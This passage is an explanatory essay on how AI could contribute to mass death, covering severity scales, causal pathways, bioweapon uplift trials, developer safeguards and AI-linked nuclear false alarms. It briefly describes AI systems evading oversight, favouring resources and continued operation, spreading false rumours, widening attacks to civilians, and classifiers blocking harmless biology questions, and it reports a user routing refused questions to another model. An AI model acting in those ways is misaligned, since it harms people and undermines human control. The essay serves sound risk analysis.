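# How AI could lead to mass death: the main scenarios and how plausible they are

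## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how a scenario is built

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence contributes to death or incapacitation on a very large scale. For example, a terrorist might get technical help from a chatbot, a general might act on a false warning from an automated system, or an AI system might pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it. Researchers, legislators and AI companies use the word "catastrophic" for such events, but their thresholds differ widely.

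Definitions of catastrophe vary so widely that two people who agree that AI "could cause a catastrophe" may have very different events in mind. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, also starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. The company's internal standard, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher bar for "severe harm", which must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold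 at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, and *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) considers events that would kill 10% of humanity or do damage on a similar scale. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, over ten million times California's figure. Surveys of experts use still other thresholds.

### A scale of severity

A mass-casualty event kills or incapacitates at least thousands of people. Past disasters give a sense of what lies above that floor. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) collects estimates for many of the largest, as does Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*

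| Level | Size today | A familiar event |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths | Far below 0.001% of humanity | The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people |
| A million deaths or more | About 0.01% of humanity per million | The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, about 2 million deaths each (Our World in Data) |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive, within about five years | The Black Death, about 10% of humanity in seven years (Fabiano) |
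| Civilisational collapse | No fixed toll: lasting loss of the institutions and industry that support most people | None worldwide; the indigenous Americas after 1492 lost about 90% of their people in a century (Our World in Data) |
| Extinction | Everyone | None for our species; the Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago |

These levels are much further apart than they sound. COVID-19 had caused around 27 million excess deaths by November 2023, according to Our World in Data's preferred estimate, or about a third of one percent of humanity. A global catastrophe would take about thirty times as many deaths. The 1918 influenza came closer, though historians disagree about how close. Our World in Data gives 50 to 100 million deaths, while Fabiano prefers a newer estimate of 17.5 million, or 0.9% of humanity, and argues that any figure above 25 million depends on implausible assumptions,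 such as that mortality was highest among children. Even 100 million deaths would have been only about 5% of the people then alive.

The figure for the Black Death is a reconstruction too. Fabiano starts from the death of a third of Europeans, which would be 5.5% of the world's population at the time, then adds 1.5% for the Middle East and North Africa at the same death rate and 3% on the assumption that China suffered half as badly as Europe. There are almost no records from Asia, and another review of the evidence estimated 5 to 15%. If 50 to 60% of Europeans died, as Our World in Data reports, Europe alone would account for 8 to 10% of humanity. Either way, the plague is a borderline case under the definition of a global catastrophe, and the only one among recorded pandemics.

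The last two levels, collapse and extinction, differ in kind from the others. Collapse concerns what stops working, and a high death toll does not guarantee it. Medieval Europe lost perhaps half its people but kept its towns, churches and kingdoms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates a collapse that survivors can repair over generations from one that they can never repair. Even a disaster that killed billions would fall short of extinction, because people live far apart, in very different conditions, and many depend little on modern infrastructure. An argument for extinction therefore needs a mechanism that reaches all of them. Our species may have come closest to extinction tens of thousands of years ago, when the breeding population outside Africa shrank by 40 to 90%. Some researchers link this to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, but Fabiano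 notes that the decline's cause and date remain uncertain, and that it stretched over hundreds of generations.

The scale also includes incapacitated people, who are alive but unable to work, move, obtain essentials or protect themselves because of injury, illness or the loss of services. California's law and OpenAI's standard both count serious injury alongside death, but "incapacitated" is slightly broader because it includes an unhurt person stranded without water or medicine. Incapacity on a large scale tends to lead to deaths, for example when nurses are too sick to treat patients or engineers are too sick to repair pumps. The estimate of 27 million excess deaths for COVID-19 already reflects this, since it includes people who died because the pandemic overloaded hospitals and damaged economies, as well as those killed by the virus itself.

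### Scenarios, pathways and causes

A scenario describes a sequence of events that could happen, rather than forecasting what will. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true exactly, because each detail must also turn out as described. A scenario is built on a pathway, a series of causal steps, each of which evidence can support or a safeguard can block. Chin breaks a pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same knowledge is useful in medical research, so the hazard can exist for years without leading to a release.

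Some specialists think building these scenarios is fantasy. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, as calling the arguments "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree, conceding that stories about future machines can become more detailed than the evidence warrants. They respond by breaking the story into steps and testing each one separately. Some of the steps can be tested, and for those this approach seems right.

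A pathway to catastrophe can begin with misuse, an accident or misalignment. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. An accident is harm that nobody intended, for example when an operator gives an unreliable system too much authority. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. ABC News describes it as behaviour in which models act without human authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

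Chin's distinction between failing at something people want and succeeding at something they do not want helps to separate accidents from misalignment. A flood-warning model that misses a flood is an example of the first, while a trading agent that discovers it can make money by spreading false rumours is an example of the second. Greater skill would make the trading agent more dangerous. Neither case requires the model to be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources and continued operation can be useful for completing a task, so a system might favour them without anything like ambition. Whether it does depends on its objective and the limits placed on it.

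### Who, if anyone, meant to kill

Another way to sort disasters is by responsibility. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, though their questions work just as well for smaller disasters. They first ask whether an intention to kill lay behind the deaths. If it did, they ask who held it. The answers give five categories, in this order:

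1. Nobody intended to kill.
2. A state intended to kill.
3. An institution, such as a company, intended to kill.
4. An individual or a small group intended to kill.
5. An AI system intended to kill, without any human intention to commit omnicide.

Critch and Tsimerman class an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims, as when a government sets out to destroy an enemy army and the war then kills nearly everybody. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them too. Since every omnicide must fall under one of the five types on the list, humanity must prevent all five to survive.

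Real disasters would rarely fit just one category. Suppose an army orders a lethal strike, a contractor secretly uses the war to attack a rival, and an AI system in command of the weapons deliberately widens the attack to civilians. A state, an institution and an AI system all meant to kill. Such cases go under the first category on the list that matches, so this disaster is classified under states.

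The rule gives each disaster a single label only once someone has decided whose intention counts. In one of the taxonomy's examples, governments send troops against robotics companies before one of the companies releases a fatal germ. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as killing by an institution, which makes sense if the intention behind the fatal act is the one that matters, but a stricter reader could stop at "state", earlier in the list. Because AI comes last, that category includes only cases in which no human state, institution or individual qualifies, so a tally by category would understate how often an AI system played a decisive part. The categories also reveal little about how people die, since a pandemic could fall under any of the five.

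### The chain from first cause to permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki describe an AI disaster as a chain of steps. Someone uses an AI system hazardously, or the system itself behaves hazardously, causing serious effects in the real world. The effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and the result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. If efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail, the loss becomes permanent, through extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Steps can overlap, and a pathway can skip some of them. For example, a slow loss of human influence might involve no acute disaster.

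The Black Death followed most of this chain without any technology. The hazard was a bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, which passed from rat fleas to people. Its effect was a disease that could kill within days. Travellers, traders and rats carried it across continents. Intervention failed because, as Our World in Data explains, nobody knew the bacterium existed or how it was transmitted, so nobody knew how to avoid it. The result was a catastrophe, but the chain stopped before its last step because the survivors kept farming, trading and governing, and the population grew back over several generations.

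Cholera is an example of the chain breaking earlier. It also spread across the world, in seven pandemics over two centuries. Once doctors understood that contaminated water and food carried it, people could prevent infection with clean water. Simple rehydration can also save most of the severely ill. People still die of cholera, but its spread is now much less likely to lead to catastrophe.

Each step in a catastrophe scenario needs its own evidence. In September 2026, ABC News reported that the AI company Anthropic had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The episode is evidence that people ask AI systems for help with dangerous biology, although Anthropic noted that such work can also serve vaccine research. It is also evidence that a safeguard worked. It doesn't show whether the person could have made the virus,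 how far it would have spread, or how health services would have coped.

A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even when every step in it looks likely. Suppose a hazard has already appeared and five further steps separate it from permanent loss, each with a 70% chance of happening once the previous step has happened. The chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Each 70% is a conditional probability, meaning it assumes the previous step has happened, and it can be much higher than the chance of the same step considered alone. For instance, a communications breakdown hampers detection, emergency response and repair together, so safeguards that look separate may fail at once. Several different chains can also lead to the same outcome, so the outcome can be more likely than any one chain.

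Sienicki and Sienicki write the final stage as a formula:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome if the catastrophe occurs. If Q were 95%, one such catastrophe in twenty would lead to a permanent outcome. The formula doesn't supply estimates for any of its quantities, and nobody has measured Q for a disaster of this size. It is useful because it shows that an argument for the catastrophe is not enough to establish extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore grade claims by how directly evidence supports them, separating mechanisms that researchers have observed, plausible extrapolations from those mechanisms, and permanent outcomes that remain speculative.

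### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents. Given a goal, they can plan, write and run code, operate other software and complete a long series of steps. Supervision ranges from approval of every action to very little. These systems can affect the physical world through people who act on their advice, through computer networks, and through the robots and other machines that some of them control. ABC News cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who judged that recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens. Reliability is harder to establish than ability because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, success in one setting does not establish it in another. Tests can also leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold, even without direct evidence, because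 it could not rule out that they had.

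## A pandemic started with the help of AI

AI companies and governments rank help with biological weapons among the most serious risks of current AI systems, mainly because disease spreads by itself. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease) can kill people on other continents long after its release.

The pathway has six steps. Someone wants to cause mass death, learns how to do it, succeeds in the practical work and releases a pathogen. The disease then spreads, and the response fails to contain it. AI systems can clearly help with the knowledge and may help with the practical work, but they contribute much less to the other steps. They rarely make someone want to kill, and the course of an outbreak depends mostly on the disease and on public health. An AI system could in principle release a pathogen on its own initiative, but the scenario usually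 begins with a person.

### How many people want a pandemic?

Hardly anyone wants to start a pandemic. Most terrorists have political aims, and a disease that spread worldwide would kill their own supporters too. The usual exception cited is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, plenty of money and trained scientists among its members. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attempts caused no known deaths. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

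Sceptics see Aum Shinrikyo's failure as evidence that biological weapons are too difficult even for rich and determined groups. People who worry about AI reply that the cult lacked competence, which a good AI adviser might supply. One case isn't enough to show who is right, but it does show that some people want to use such weapons.

The risk depends on how many people both want to cause a pandemic and are able to. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would start a pandemic if able to. Among 30,000 people with the necessary skill, the expected number who would do so is 0.003. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, the expected number would be 0.3, even if nobody's intentions changed. This calculation assumes that newly capable people are as dangerous as those who trained for years. They may be more dangerous, since long training probably discourages impulsive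 people, or less dangerous, since they may give up sooner.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a more careful version of this argument, using historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that AI also helps them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths per year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. These estimates depend mostly on the assumptions, and laboratory trials have not yet shown an effect as large as the one assumed.

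A pandemic could also come from a state weapons programme, rather than from a lone attacker or a cult. American intelligence agencies judge in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes (cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Such a programme doesn't need thousands of people who want to kill. Most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A government would normally prefer a weapon it could control to one that causes a pandemic, but a laboratory working on dangerous pathogens can also release one by accident. The scarcity of would-be mass murderers is therefore a good reason to doubt that someone would start a pandemic deliberately, but not a reason to doubt that a laboratory could start one by accident.

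### Help on paper

AI models now clearly know a lot about biology. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But this result doesn't show whether a model makes the people who use it more capable. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person without it.

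AI can make novices much better at written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

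Earlier studies found less benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, 50 experts and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4, and the benefit was at most mild and not statistically significant. In a controlled trial of two 2025 models from Anthropic, participants scored 2.53 times as high as the control group with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The trials used different tasks and scoring systems, so their results can't be read as a trend, though better models do seem to give more help.

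A recent trial offers only weak evidence to the contrary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study done before the release of Beam, a new AI model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, as their only resource. The developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the sample was small and contained a large outlier, and every participant had an AI model. Comparing the two models can suggest whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but measuring how much either one helps would require a group without AI.

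Plans also have to work. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its model without the safeguards used for the general public. Biologists who worked with it on catastrophic scenarios gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They judged the resulting scenarios largely feasible. When the company's science fellows did a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because the practical details had significant gaps. The model's first answers were optimistic, and it overstated what a design could achieve until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others kept them in their plans.

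### Help in the laboratory

The most common objection to this scenario is that people can't learn to do laboratory biology from reading alone. The work depends on "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people acquire by doing a task and watching others do it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to work without instruction on tasks that together imitate making a virus. The staff who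 judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting about 19% of one group and 40% of the other to succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

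Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial ended, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. The trial is decent evidence against 2025 models having a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a small effect.

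One reason people who do so much better on written tests do no better in the laboratory is that specialists write the test questions, which already contain the right technical terms and relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and is less able to notice a wrong answer. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. On the one task where the researchers could check, neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of photographs uploaded predicted success.

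Laboratory work also involves many steps in sequence, and one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a procedure has ten steps and a person has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of finishing is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Raising the chance for each step to 85% raises the chance of finishing to about 20%. This simple model treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, but it shows why good advice on single questions may produce few finished projects, and why modest improvements in that advice could produce a seemingly sudden jump in the number finished.

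A later analysis weakens the view that participants failed because of poor manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a paper from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on a decision that participants made at a computer before starting the handwork for one of the core tasks. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group were recorded as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41%.

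So bad advice from the models had stopped many people before their manual skill was tested. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Some of the people who chose wrongly would surely have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Even so, newer models remove obstacles like wrong advice, but not a lack of manual skill.

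*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, goes further. It argues that the phrase lumps together many kinds of know-how, that some misuse would require only basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard. The Cambridge trial gives this argument some support. Specialists had expected the easiest core task to be hard, because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it unaided. But about 95% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though the organisers had given them a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to do this and obtain a laboratory and supplies, all in secret.

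Novices therefore still seem to face a practical barrier, though it is probably lower than it was in 2025. Laboratory trials have produced much less evidence about people with some training, who need less help and know better what to ask.

### What the developers conclude, and what they block

AI companies have to decide what to release before the evidence is complete, and they have mostly chosen to treat possible dangers as real. OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It applied this label to its main GPT-5 reasoning model in 2025 as a precaution, and within a year doing so had become routine. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, including the smallest and cheapest. Anthropic similarly applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer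 rule out the danger.

Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds. The first is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident either way, and treats the model as having crossed this threshold. With its safeguards in place, it judges the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". The second is whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

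That conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence from outside the company, pointed out that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Two of those three thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Replacing one member of a panel that small could change the finding. Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from Gemini 3 Pro highly uncertain because there is so little historical or experimental data.

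The word "low" also describes the risk with safeguards on. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its tests showed Claude Fable 5, the public version of an earlier model, could significantly help a malicious actor. The company had therefore launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange, and when one detects a restricted topic, a less capable model answers instead. At launch this also happened to questions from students and patients. After retraining the classifiers to recognise harmless questions, the company cut the number of switches to the less capable model by about 85%.

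Professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons remained blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest models, which are two versions of the same underlying model. The public gets the version with strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the other. This seems a sensible compromise, but it covers only Anthropic's models.

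### Who asks for help

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a rare view of real requests through five cases, including the blocked chikungunya proposal. In another, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these had given mainly clerical help. In a third, Claude drafted a complete grant proposal on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, which can't spread from person to person, and the classifiers allowed most of that work too.

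Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and the same experiments could lead to vaccines or painkillers. A wider check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat.

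The chikungunya case also shows that a safeguard can keep Claude from answering without stopping the research. The people running the service behind the request regained access within days of the ban, and they sent the questions that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model.

Unlike the novices in the Cambridge trial, the people in these cases had training, colleagues and laboratories, and they already knew what to ask. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and concedes that no classifier can reliably determine a specialist's intentions. It responds by checking who the user is, which helps against impostors but does little to stop a government that employs real scientists.

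### Spread and response

The death toll after a release depends largely on the share of people who catch the disease and the share of those infected who die. Multiplying the two gives the share of humanity killed. A disease that infected half the world would have to kill more than a fifth of those infected to cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of everyone alive.

COVID-19, which caused about 27 million excess deaths, fell far short of the threshold for a global catastrophe, and so did the 1918 influenza. If the 1918 influenza killed the same share of today's population, it would cause roughly 75 million to 400 million deaths, depending on which estimate of its original toll is right. Even the highest figure is about half that threshold, and modern medicine would prevent many of those deaths. A disease would have to be far worse still to kill everyone.

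A deliberate release may differ from a natural outbreak, since someone might choose a worse disease or start it in several places. But a severe disease doesn't necessarily spread easily. Bird flu does not pass efficiently between humans, though Anthropic notes that it has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. A release also might not cause a pandemic, because many chains of infection die out by chance or an effective response stops them.

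Speed matters greatly in that response. Suppose infections double every five days. After 60 days, or 12 doublings, one infection has become about 4,000. Detecting the outbreak ten days earlier would leave about 1,000 infected people to trace and isolate, a quarter as many. If AI helps health agencies notice unusual illness even slightly sooner, it could save many lives.

AI could also speed up vaccine development, but trials and manufacturing took most of the time in 2020. Scientists had a design for one of the main COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January, and the first authorisations came in December. AI may also shorten trials and manufacturing, which need volunteers, factories and regulators, though probably less than it shortens design.

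An exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1 gives a direct but narrow indication of how AI could help defenders. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, the teams produced only written plans, and the difficulty of turning a plan into laboratory results slows defenders as well as attackers.

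Optimists point out that defenders have more people and money, can work openly, and can get vetted access to the strongest models. Pessimists reply that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defence has to reach billions of people through governments that may hesitate or quarrel. Both are right, and the balance between attackers and defenders probably changes once a pathogen is released. Before a release, defenders can use AI as readily as attackers and have far more resources. Afterwards, the response depends on hospitals, factories and public trust, where AI can help less, so it shouldn't be relied on to end a pandemic quickly.

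### Putting a number on the risk

The largest survey of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the same institute later questioned a panel of 77 about the Cambridge trial, including 30 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The definition they were given also included outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage, and it explicitly counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

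| Panel and assumption | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2025 experts, no special assumption | 0.3% |
| 2025 experts, if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| 2025 experts, if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |
| Later panel, before learning the trial's results | 0.3% |
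| Later panel, after learning them | 0.2% |
| Later panel, if a repeat trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

If the yearly chance stays constant, 0.3% a year amounts to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. These forecasts are for an epidemic that kills more than a fairly low threshold number of people. COVID-19 killed about 270 times that number, and a global catastrophe would kill more than 8,000 times as many. The forecasts don't estimate how far deaths would exceed the threshold. Raising the yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic only just reached the threshold, and over 300,000 if each were as deadly as COVID-19.

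The condition attached to the 1.5% figure had already been met. Most of the experts expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do so in April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk of 1.5%, yet the later panel estimated 0.3% even before it saw the laboratory results. The panel was a different group of people, so nobody had necessarily changed their mind, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat the fivefold increase as a measurement. People may give a striking test result more weight when they imagine it than when it has become ordinary news.

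The later panel had also expected AI to help more in the laboratory than it did. Its median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists overestimated the most and the superforecasters the least. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, which makes sense if novices with chatbots were never the main source of the danger. The median itself doesn't deserve much weight, because the middle half of the first-round forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

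The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that two safeguards together would remove most of the added risk, lowering the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. They assumed that developers would keep control of the most capable models and protect them against users who try to talk them out of their rules, and that major economies would make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders. But a company can't take back a model that it has released for anyone to download, and a law in one country doesn't bind a supplier in another.

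Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of people with AI to finish the core tasks if the Cambridge trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The reanalysis of the participants' notebooks gives some reason to think these figures are too low, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the 2025 group back.

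## A nuclear war that AI helps to start

Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, so this scenario, unlike an engineered pandemic, begins with weapons that already exist. AI could make someone more likely to use them. It could produce or support a false alarm, give advice that favours escalation, leave leaders less time to decide, or make a first strike look feasible by finding an enemy's hidden weapons.

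### How a launch decision is made

Procedures differ between countries and much about them is secret, but the American one is fairly well known. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Operators at warning centres judge whether the signals represent an attack. Senior commanders then brief the president and present options prepared in advance. Only the president can order a launch, and no one else has to agree. Launch crews check that the order is authentic before carrying it out.

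A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. After operators assess the warning, the president may have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch. The main reason to hurry is that an attack could destroy land-based missiles before they leave the ground. But a leader can wait, because submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. A false warning therefore leads to nuclear war only if the people assessing it believe it and the leader then decides not to wait.

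### The false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Relations between the two countries were very tense, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

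Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order retaliation on evidence of five missiles. The common claim that he saved the world is therefore too strong, though there were few other obstacles left and very little time.

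An AI system could have made that night safer or more dangerous, depending largely on what information it used. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes systems that could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, combine data from several kinds of sensor, and look for signs of faulty equipment. Such a system might well have recognised the problem in 1983, when the radars contradicted the satellites. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see opportunities as well as risks in bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command, partly because such systems could improve warning and make a leader more confident about waiting.

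A system that used only the satellite images could have repeated the original computer's mistake. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers must train warning systems on tests and simulations, which may not include a rare alignment of satellite, sun and cloud. Petrov used his knowledge of strategy as well as the images. A current language model could easily make his argument about the five missiles, but it could also write a fluent explanation of why an enemy might start an attack with only five.

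Fewer false alarms do not guarantee fewer disasters, because people may trust a better system too much. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of this "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. As an invented example, suppose an old system produces ten false alarms a decade and officers believe 1% of them, or 0.1 a decade. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a decade but officers believe 20% of them, the number believed doubles to 0.2. In general, a tenfold cut in false alarms helps only if officers become less than ten times as likely to believe each one.

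False intelligence from an AI system has already brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the military had made plans to act on the report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) states that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate it.

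The story rests on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the error. Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons, and none of those steps was likely. The incident is better evidence for the first step of the pathway, in which a false report circulates and people start acting on it.

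### Advice that favours escalation

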